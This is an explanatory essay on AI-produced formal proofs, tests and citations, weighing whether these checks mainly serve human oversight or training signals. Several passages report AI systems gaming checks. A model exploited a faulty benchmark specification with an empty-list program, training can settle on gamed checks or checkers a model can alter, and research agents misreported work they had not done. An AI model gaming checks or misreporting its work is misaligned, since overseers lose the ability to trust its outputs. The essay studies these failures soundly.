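# Proofs, citations and tests from AI: whether they help people check the work or let agents check themselves

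## What a machine-checkable output is and who can use the check

A machine-checkable output is AI output that a mechanical procedure can accept or reject. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, commonly produce three kinds. Formal proofs are arguments written in a language that software can verify step by step. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Citations point to a source where a reader or another model can look up a claim. Interest in all three has grown as AI produces more work. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that AI now produces code faster than people can review it.

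The idea is much older than AI. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces it to al-Khwarizmi, who described a way to partly check a multiplication. In the modern version, a user gives a program an input *x* and gets back an answer *y* and a certificate *w*. A separate checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is the right answer for *x*. The user doesn't need to trust or even understand the program that found *y*, but does need to trust the checker, which is usually far simpler.

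### The output, the checker and the specification

A machine check involves an output, a checker and a specification. The output is what the model produces. The checker is the procedure that accepts or rejects the output, such as a proof assistant, a test run or a second model that compares a claim with its source. The specification describes what the output is supposed to achieve. For programs, it often consists of a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the result must relate to the input.

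The specification is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be no larger than the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers that could be out of order. The program is useless, but a better checker would not help, because accepting the program is correct under that specification.

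The repair is to add that the output contains the same items as the input. Even this needs some care. "Every item in the output also occurs in the input" sounds close enough, but the empty list still gets through, and so does 1, 2, 2 as the answer for 1, 5, 2. What the specification needs is the same items, each the same number of times, so that the output is a rearrangement (a permutation) of the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives the full requirement for a sorting program *f* in one line:

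$$\forall l,\ \mathrm{permutation}(f(l),\, l)\ \wedge\ \mathrm{IsSorted}(f(l))$$

In words: for every list *l*, the result of running *f* on *l* is a permutation of *l* and is in order.

The empty-list program has appeared in a real benchmark. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs along with proofs that the programs met given specifications. One task was to sort a list and remove its duplicates. The specification included a condition on the items, but an error in how it counted them let the empty list satisfy it, and a model returned the empty list with a valid proof.

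### How a proof assistant accepts a proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author writes a formal statement of the theorem or program property, then supplies a proof of it. For the sorting program, the formal statement is the line above with the actual program in place of *f*. The proof has two parts, one showing that the result is always a permutation of the input and the other that it is always in order.

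Authors seldom write out every logical step. They use commands called tactics to find and fill in steps, and the software assembles the results into a complete proof. The kernel, the proof assistant's small core, then accepts the proof only if each step is valid. Lean's kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture. Everything outside the kernel can be full of bugs, including the tactics and the language model that proposed the proof, because the kernel still checks every step they produce.

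This guarantee is strong because it covers every list anyone could feed the program, and there are infinitely many, but it applies only to the formal statement. Given the order-only version of the statement, the kernel will accept the empty-list program, with a proof that takes almost no work. The lecture gives an example from arithmetic. Someone wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but writes a theorem about a prime *p* that is equal to 4. No such prime exists, so there is no case in which the theorem could be false, and Lean accepts it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they meant.

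Two other gaps are easier to detect. An author can leave a hole in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, or assume something extra as an axiom. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including holes, so anyone who runs it can see both. A proof also covers only what is in the formal statement. A sorting program that has been proved correct could still take a week to sort a thousand numbers, because the line above contains nothing about speed.

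### How a unit test passes a program

A unit test runs a piece of code on a particular input and checks the result. A test for the sorting program might feed it 3, 1, 2 and pass if it returns 1, 2, 3.

Tests don't quite fit the three-part scheme. A test suite is an output, because the model produces it, but it is also a partial specification of what the program should do. The checker is the test run. So a model that writes both a program and its tests has written part of the standard for judging that program. Nothing quite like this happens with a proof if someone else wrote the formal statement.

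The test on 3, 1, 2 rejects the empty-list program, which the kernel could not do with the order-only statement. But the test doesn't check any other list. A program could pass a suite of ten tests by storing the right answers for those ten lists and returning an empty list for anything else. Lahiri distinguishes testing, which checks a specification against finitely many inputs, from proof, which checks it against all possible inputs.

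Trying more inputs helps, up to a point. A tester can generate ten thousand random lists and check a property of each result, which avoids writing out every answer by hand. But if the property is only that the result is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass every time. Comparing results with stored answers catches that program but can reject good ones. If the task is to sort people by age and two of them are both 40, either order is correct, and a test that expects one order will fail a program that produces the other.

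Another kind of check falls between tests and proofs. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a sorting program that returns a certificate with each sorted list, recording which position in the input each item came from. A short checker then confirms that the list is in order, that the certificate uses every input position exactly once, and that each item matches the one at its recorded position. Checking time grows only in proportion to the list's length. The check covers every run that happens, which no test suite does, but it can't show in advance, as a proof can, that the next run will be correct.

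### How a checker judges a citation

With citations, the specification is written in ordinary language, so the checker has to interpret as well as compute. Citation support means that the cited passage says what the sentence citing it claims. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this into a test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A passage *P* supports a sentence *s* if an ordinary reader would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage doesn't mention his age, but it gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A reader who does the subtraction would agree with the claim, so the passage supports it.

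People can apply this test themselves. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) had human raters judge whether the source fully supported all of the information in an answer, took the majority verdict, and then used a trained classifier in place of the raters. More recent work often gives the job to a language model with written instructions. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tells the model to rate a statement "fully supported" if the passage supports *most* of the information in it, so a sentence with one wrong detail could pass under this rule but fail under the older one. A kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

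A checker might also check whether a citation's link works and whether the page is relevant, before checking whether it supports the claim. Suppose the model that wrote the sorting program adds that a certain library's sort function keeps people of equal age in their original order, and links to the library's manual. The link may be dead or lead to a page about something else. Or it may lead to the right page, which describes the sort function at length but never mentions ties. The citation would then look correct without supporting the claim.

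AI citations often link to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations, depending on the model, supported the claim. The exact figures may be off because a language model judged the citations and had to mark uncertain cases as failures, though the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. The gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

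Confirming that a source supports a claim doesn't show that the source is right. If the manual is out of date, a model can cite it faithfully and still mislead the reader. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their definition, as something to measure separately.

### Three uses of one check

When a checker applies the repaired specification to the sorting program, the verdict has three quite different uses.

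A person can use the check to decide whether to accept the work. Someone who receives a program with a proof can read the one-line specification and see that the kernel accepted the proof, without ever looking at the code. Lean has a tool for this called comparator. A trusted person writes a file with the formal statement and a gap for the proof, and another person or an AI model submits the proof. The tool confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, that it uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it; a stricter setting adds several independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and recommends the tool for both. It lists the assumptions that remain even then, among others that no human made a mistake in the formal statement. Unlike the other uses, this one requires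 that a person can understand the check. McConnell and colleagues insisted that, besides having a simple checker, a user must find it easy to understand *why* the certificate proves the answer.

A training run can use the same verdict as a score. For example, the model writes sixteen sorting programs, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure makes programs like the successful ones more likely in future. This is called training on verifiable rewards. It works without anyone understanding the programs or the check, and the checker may deliver millions of verdicts that no one looks at. A bad specification therefore does more harm in training. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the empty-list program passes, and because it is about the easiest program to write, training would favour it, even though a person who ran it once would notice the problem.

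Finally, an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools) can run the check on its own work and revise before handing anything over. An error message is more useful for this than a bare pass or fail. If the agent's first program drops repeated numbers, a failed test shows it which list went wrong. In Bursuc and colleagues' experiment, the model got the error messages back when the checker rejected a program or its proof, and it usually had five attempts in all. Agents can also check whether the links in their citations work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, gave models a tool that tests this. With GPT-5.1, the share of dead links in the answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool does not test whether the linked pages support the claims.

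A developer can use the same checker for three purposes at once: helping a person decide whether to accept the work, scoring attempts in training, and letting an agent correct its own mistakes. A person benefits from a specification short enough to read and a result that is easy to follow. But training runs and agents need a check that is hard to fool and takes little time or compute to repeat, even if the proof that passes is ten thousand lines that no human will ever open. Which of these uses gains the most when developers train models to produce proofs, tests and citations?

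## The view that checkable outputs let people oversee work they cannot follow

One view is that people gain the most from checkable outputs, because a check lets them accept or reject work they could never read. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for anyone to review directly. On this view, a checker does the long part of the review and leaves people a part short enough to do properly.

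### The short question and the long answer

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, starts from a complaint by colleagues in a research lab that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim, trust the text and move on. One colleague had noticed students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain why, or spot the errors in it. Miranda accepts this, but objects that the complaint treats all checking as one person reading a lot of text. In mathematics, checking a proof is separate from checking what it proves. Few people could go through a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line, but the theorem is short. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel can check it, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem.

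Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, quotes the formal statement from a Lean proof that an AI model wrote in August 2026. In ordinary notation, for natural numbers *n*, *a*, *b* and *c*, it is:

$$n \ge 3,\quad a > 0,\quad b > 0,\quad c > 0 \ \Longrightarrow\ a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

The proof behind that line is 13 million lines long. A mathematician who knows some Lean can compare the line with the textbook theorem in a minute or so, and it would take no longer if the proof were ten times the size. The argument is attractive mainly because better models will presumably produce longer and stranger proofs, but how much a person has to check depends on the statement.

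Miranda doesn't think that share is trivial. A wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, and a person still has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, so skimming is still a danger. But checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. Miranda added a note after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Miranda didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and saw that as a reason for more formal proof, because expert review alone will not keep up with arguments like this.

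The essay also claims, much more boldly, that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. If so, most oversight would consist of asking the right question. This is the weakest part of the case, because Miranda gives no formal statement of love or anything like it. The essay discusses limits such as Gödel's result that some true statements have no proof, but having no statement to prove seems a much more immediate obstacle.

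Lahiri makes a similar argument about code. Developers used to write programs with some help from AI. Now they often supervise the AI, and some accept whatever it produces without looking at it. Lahiri argues that once this happens, a formal specification is the only scalable way to check that the program does what its user wanted.

Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could return 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with the repeated number gone altogether. A typical model keeps one copy without asking. If the user wanted repeated numbers gone, Lahiri's two-line postcondition makes that explicit: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The user can read those two lines and leave the code to the checker. (Even they have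 a hole, since 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies both.)

Textbooks agree on the wording of Fermat's Last Theorem, but when a user asks for code to "remove duplicates", only the user knows what that meant. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only final judge of a specification, and that tools should make judging it easy. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped build, does this with tests. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, meaning that each shared element should appear once, TiCoder discards the candidates that repeat it.

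In a study of 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, which asked them questions about a few examples, up from 40% without it. They also found the work less taxing. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it supports the central claim quite directly, because answering the questions helped the developers judge the code better.

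### Quotations for human raters

Some years earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had tried a similar division of labour with citations. They built WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links, save passages and then write an answer that cited them. The citations were meant to help the people who rated the answers. Raters comparing two long answers about, say, how vaccines work could check each claim against a quoted passage instead of researching the subject themselves, which is slow and leaves a lot to their own opinion. They preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

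GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built at Google DeepMind, made the evidence even easier to check. It paired each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both criteria 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on a set that called for longer explanations. When the system could decline the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

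With quotations, a rater doesn't have to search for evidence but still has to read each one, so the work grows with the number of claims. A quotation can also support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A formal proof avoids both problems, at least where someone can state the claim formally.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

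The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, is the case that best fits this argument. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, Anthropic's model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files with no comments. There was no paper for a journal to referee, because Alpöge chose not to publish a prose draft that ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof from start to finish.

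One day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expresses "full confidence" that it is correct. They organised the statement around four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted on his blog Xena eight days before the release, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard wrote them for anyone who meets a Lean proof by an AI model and wants to know whether to believe it. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises the questions as how the formal statement is worded, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the kernel might have bugs.

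**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** This was the easiest to answer, because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's final theorem uses it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition, which amounts to this:

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}:\quad \zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

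In words, the real part of *s* is ½ wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The statement excludes *s* = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input.

The definition fits on a line because Mathlib already contains the zeta function, the complex numbers and the definitions they depend on. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the library has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition. It was also in the library before Alpöge had a proof, so neither he nor Claude chose the standard that the proof had to meet.

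One check is whether the code compiles. Compiling means running Lean over the source files, which builds every definition and proof and reports an error wherever something doesn't work. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors, and their builds produced the same exported proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, finished on the day of the release. He also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. This check was needed because an edited definition there could have changed the meaning of the final theorem.

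**Does the code prove that statement?** A library can compile and still prove something else. For example, it might define its own "Riemann hypothesis" that looks like Mathlib's but is trivially true. Comparator is designed to catch this by checking a library's theorems against a file of trusted statements. The community wrote that file, importing only Mathlib. It contained the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, including the analogous claim for Dirichlet L-functions. Comparator and a similar mode of con-leche, a newer, independent checker, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched the statements in the file. The proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

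**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** Nobody can rule this out by reading 17 million lines, so the volunteers ran several checkers with different code, reasoning that a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to pass them all. Lean files can also run programs while they compile, and a malicious file might interfere with the check, so the volunteers exported the proof to a data file, about 62 gigabytes unpacked, which a checker reads without running anything from the source. Nanoda, a checker written in the programming language Rust, accepted the file after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64 threads.

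Unusually for proof checkers, con-leche and its companion con-ron each come with a formal proof, assuming standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts building con-leche over the summer, after AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The same family of models therefore produced both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This would be a concern if con-leche had been the only checker, but two older checkers, nanoda and Lean's own kernel, also accepted the proof.

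The certification came while some runs were still unfinished. Lean's kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules one by one on the first day. But Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November its run over the complete export still had no result, and neither did the last stage of the comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. Three days later a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines in its compact form. Rubinstein ran comparator on it in the strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Less than a week after the release, mathematicians had about as strong a reason to accept the theorem as a machine check can give, though none of them had followed the argument.

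### What the certification depended on

The volunteers had a vetted one-line statement, but many problems don't come with one. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts needed, so a recent attempt just to state the conjecture took more than 10,000 lines of new code. Someone has to read those lines and confirm that they state the conjecture correctly before relying on a proof of it.

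Proofs about software usually need a new specification, because a program's specification is rarely in a library. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind system was used to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The system's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that set out the specifications and describe how the processor executes machine code, and Lean's kernel can't check whether those lines are correct. The proof is about 250 times as long as the part people have to trust, so they have much less to check, but 26,000 lines would still fill several hundred pages.

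*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's account that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then audited the work and flagged one percent of the codebase for people to look at again. The agents chose that one percent, so the reviewers relied on the agents' judgement for this step, although the kernel still checked every proof. There is also some direct evidence that the specifications were demanding enough to be useful. When the researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known security holes, it found the holes and showed that those versions could not be verified.

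Many people were also eager to check the Riemann proof, since thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Within hours of the release, they were lending machines, compiling the code and reading Mathlib's definitions by hand. Less famous theorems get less checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of them nobody had yet answered all four questions. Anyone with the time and a large enough computer could have run the tests, but people hadn't done so. He had no reason to think the proofs would fail.

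Checking a proof can take more memory than a reviewer's computer has, as Buzzard found with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof. He put the code in a sandbox, since a program that no person has read could in theory delete his files, and tried to compile it, but his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

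Buzzard reported in another post on Xena, *FLT* (2026), that the code compiled on that machine, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib, and that comparator accepted the result. The outcome mattered little, because he had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem's existing proof was sound. But the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof, so the check was the only reason to believe the result. If only the developer has a computer big enough to run such a check, outsiders need the developer's help to verify its work.

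Checking an exported proof takes fewer computing resources than compiling one. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for the Riemann proof and comparator about 100, which is more than most laptops have but which a university could easily provide. But proofs are growing quickly. De Moura, who created Lean, knows of one project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers does not scale to that size. Rewriting proofs may help as much as using bigger machines. The compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 794 modules to compile, compared with 175,187 in the original.

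## The view that a check is first of all a training signal

The volunteers who certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran Lean to decide whether to believe a finished argument. On another view, a check is valuable mainly because an AI system can run it repeatedly on its own and use the results to improve, and helping people decide what to believe is a side benefit.

### Knowledge a system can verify for itself

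Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, made the argument in two short essays dated 14 and 15 November 2001. The later one, *Verification, The Key to AI*, states what Sutton calls the verification principle: an AI system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Otherwise people have to find and correct its errors, and the system can't develop beyond what they can monitor and understand.

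Early chess programs followed rules that programmers had written for each kind of position. There were too many kinds, the rules interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, instead searched ahead to check whether a move led to a good position. But people had tuned its formula for scoring positions, and Deep Blue couldn't test that formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved its own formula. CYC, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, was at the other extreme. A system like that may contain "birds have wings" but have no way to check whether that is true.

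Sutton's essay from the previous day describes a robot with a visual chair detector, which depends on people to tell it which detections were right. If the robot can try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without them. Building such tests takes a lot of work. To verify even a short sentence like "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor", the robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and recognising the lunchroom.

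Miranda also starts from short statements that take a lot of checking, but wants a person to read the statement. Sutton wants the system to do the checking so that its designers don't have to make sure its knowledge is correct. The designers still have to decide what counts as success. A robot that learns by sitting will count a sturdy table as a chair, and Sutton describes the result as a recogniser of a "sittable thing".

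### Wei's verifier's law

In July 2025 Jason Wei, an AI researcher, claimed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The essay starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, for example, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

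Reinforcement learning needs tasks, attempts and a score for each attempt. The model makes the attempts, so once people have a supply of tasks, they usually lack only the score. This is why Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a maths competition or a thorough test suite for code.

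Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense. Proofs, tests and citations have them to different degrees:

| Property | Formal proof | Unit tests | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the formal statement is fixed | Yes, for the inputs tested | Yes for a working link; readers can disagree about support |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Often, though very long proofs take minutes or hours | Usually | Yes for a link; a model or person must read the page to judge support |
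| Scale: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a model does the judging |
| Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the work | Very low noise relative to the formal statement | Depends on which inputs the tests cover | Noisy for support |
| Graded reward: better attempts score higher | No, a nearly finished proof fails | Yes, by share of tests passed | Yes, by share of claims supported |

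None of the five requires a person to understand the check, which McConnell and colleagues had insisted on.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence considerably. If researchers mostly publish checkable tasks, the solved ones will mostly be checkable, whether or not checkability helped AI solve them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that works by guessing and checking, is a better example. One of its typical problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, has all five properties, since a smaller hexagon is always a better answer. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years. The word "solvable" makes this prediction harder to disprove, because a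 defender of the law can always say that an unsolved problem wasn't solvable.

### How verdicts change a model

Suppose a model writes eight sorting programs, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. A common training method then compares each attempt with the others at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced this method as group relative policy optimization. Attempt *i* gets an "advantage":

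$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *μ* is the mean reward of the group, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. When *k* of *G* attempts pass and every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √12 / 8, about 0.433. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The training procedure then makes the tokens in the passing programs more likely and those in the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The update uses eight checks and involves no person, though somebody had to write the specification beforehand.

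In *DeepSeekMath*, a second trained model produced the scores. DeepSeek later replaced that model with fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes how the company used such rules to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any human-written examples of reasoning. The rules scored outputs by matching answers, running code and checking the format.

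The method gives every token in a program the same credit. A passing program may contain a pointless loop, and the tokens in that loop get the same +1.73 as the rest. This is a bigger problem for agents, which may take hundreds of steps before a test suite returns one result. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe early attempts to score individual turns, but consider assigning credit within a long chain of decisions largely unsolved.

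If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance of this is:

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight attempts, that comes to about 10% for a task the model solves one time in four, but 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for a small Llama model from Meta. With groups of eight attempts, the model would have learned nothing from 44% of the problems, and even with groups of 64, it would have learned nothing from 17%. A perfect checker wouldn't help with these problems, so Wei's equivalence holds only if the training environment also contains tasks that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

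Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The only success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about +2.65 with the division and +0.875 without it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing favours questions on which nearly all attempts get the same verdict. Without the division, hard questions with only a few correct answers get less weight, though they may be the most useful to learn from.

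### What a million verdicts are worth

These mechanics suggest that if a checker runs millions of times in training for each time a person consults it, improving it should help the agent far more than the person. Recording the success rates that Bay and Yearick used took 64 attempts at each problem, or about 13.8 million verdicts, before any training began. A person might consult a checker a few times a day.

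The number of times a check is used doesn't measure its value, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise, though the premise is plausible. A wrong verdict on Signal's code could leave a security hole in software that millions of people rely on, while a wrong verdict in training changes the scores in one group of eight among millions of others.

There is also evidence that a check can be much less accurate when it is used for training than when a person relies on it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that training rewarded the mistake. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most of the seven combinations of model and subject still did about as well on the final test as with clean data. Alibaba's Qwen model tolerated up to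 70% wrong answers in maths and science. Llama got worse at 50%, and so did Qwen on graph problems.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a theory of why this might be. It sums up a checker in one number:

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. As long as *J* is above zero, errors mainly slow learning and don't change where it ends up. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary was at zero, as predicted.

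A checker that accepts 80% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5, so training with it should still work. But if a person uses it to screen 400 programs, of which 100 are correct, it accepts 80 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, so more than half of what it accepts is wrong. A more accurate checker would help that person a great deal, whereas in training it would mostly make the run finish sooner.

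This holds for errors scattered more or less at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite side and points out that real errors are often systematic. It treats faulty checkers as an engineering problem that developers can often fix, and wrong reference answers as the more persistent problem. But systematic errors in a checker can do damage too. A sorting checker that is wrong only about the empty-list program has a *J* close to 1, yet training could still settle on that program, which would be a simple case of gaming the check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, also includes cases where the model can alter its own checker, and there is no reason to expect the resulting errors to be random.

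Who benefits also depends on what somebody improves. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof many times faster than nanoda did. In training, a speed-up like that would allow many more attempts for the same money. It might also determine whether an outsider with one borrowed machine can run the check at all. A clearer display of the formal statement would help the outsider but not the training run.

### Checkable tasks and open-ended ones

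If Wei is right, AI should be improving fastest at tasks with good checks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe roughly this pattern in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They write that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that there is a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They make this point while discussing how to measure whether AI can automate AI research, and the evidence they cite there is a study all three co-wrote.

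In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

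The agents had a kind of check, since they could send drafts to AI reviewers. Those reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The verdicts were fairly accurate, but the agents couldn't make good use of them. Training on such verdicts, the subject of Wei's law, might change that, but the study didn't train anything.

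That study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. A larger study supports the same conclusion. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories set conditions for each follow-up. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records.

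These results fit the law but are weak evidence for it. Besides being hard to verify, open-ended research takes longer than a typical benchmark, requires choosing what to work on, and is graded by experts with high standards. Any of these other differences could produce a gap. A study of two papers at one point in time also can't show that the gap is growing. A better test would turn conditions like the scientists' into a reward, train a model on it, and see whether independent experts liked the model's papers more.

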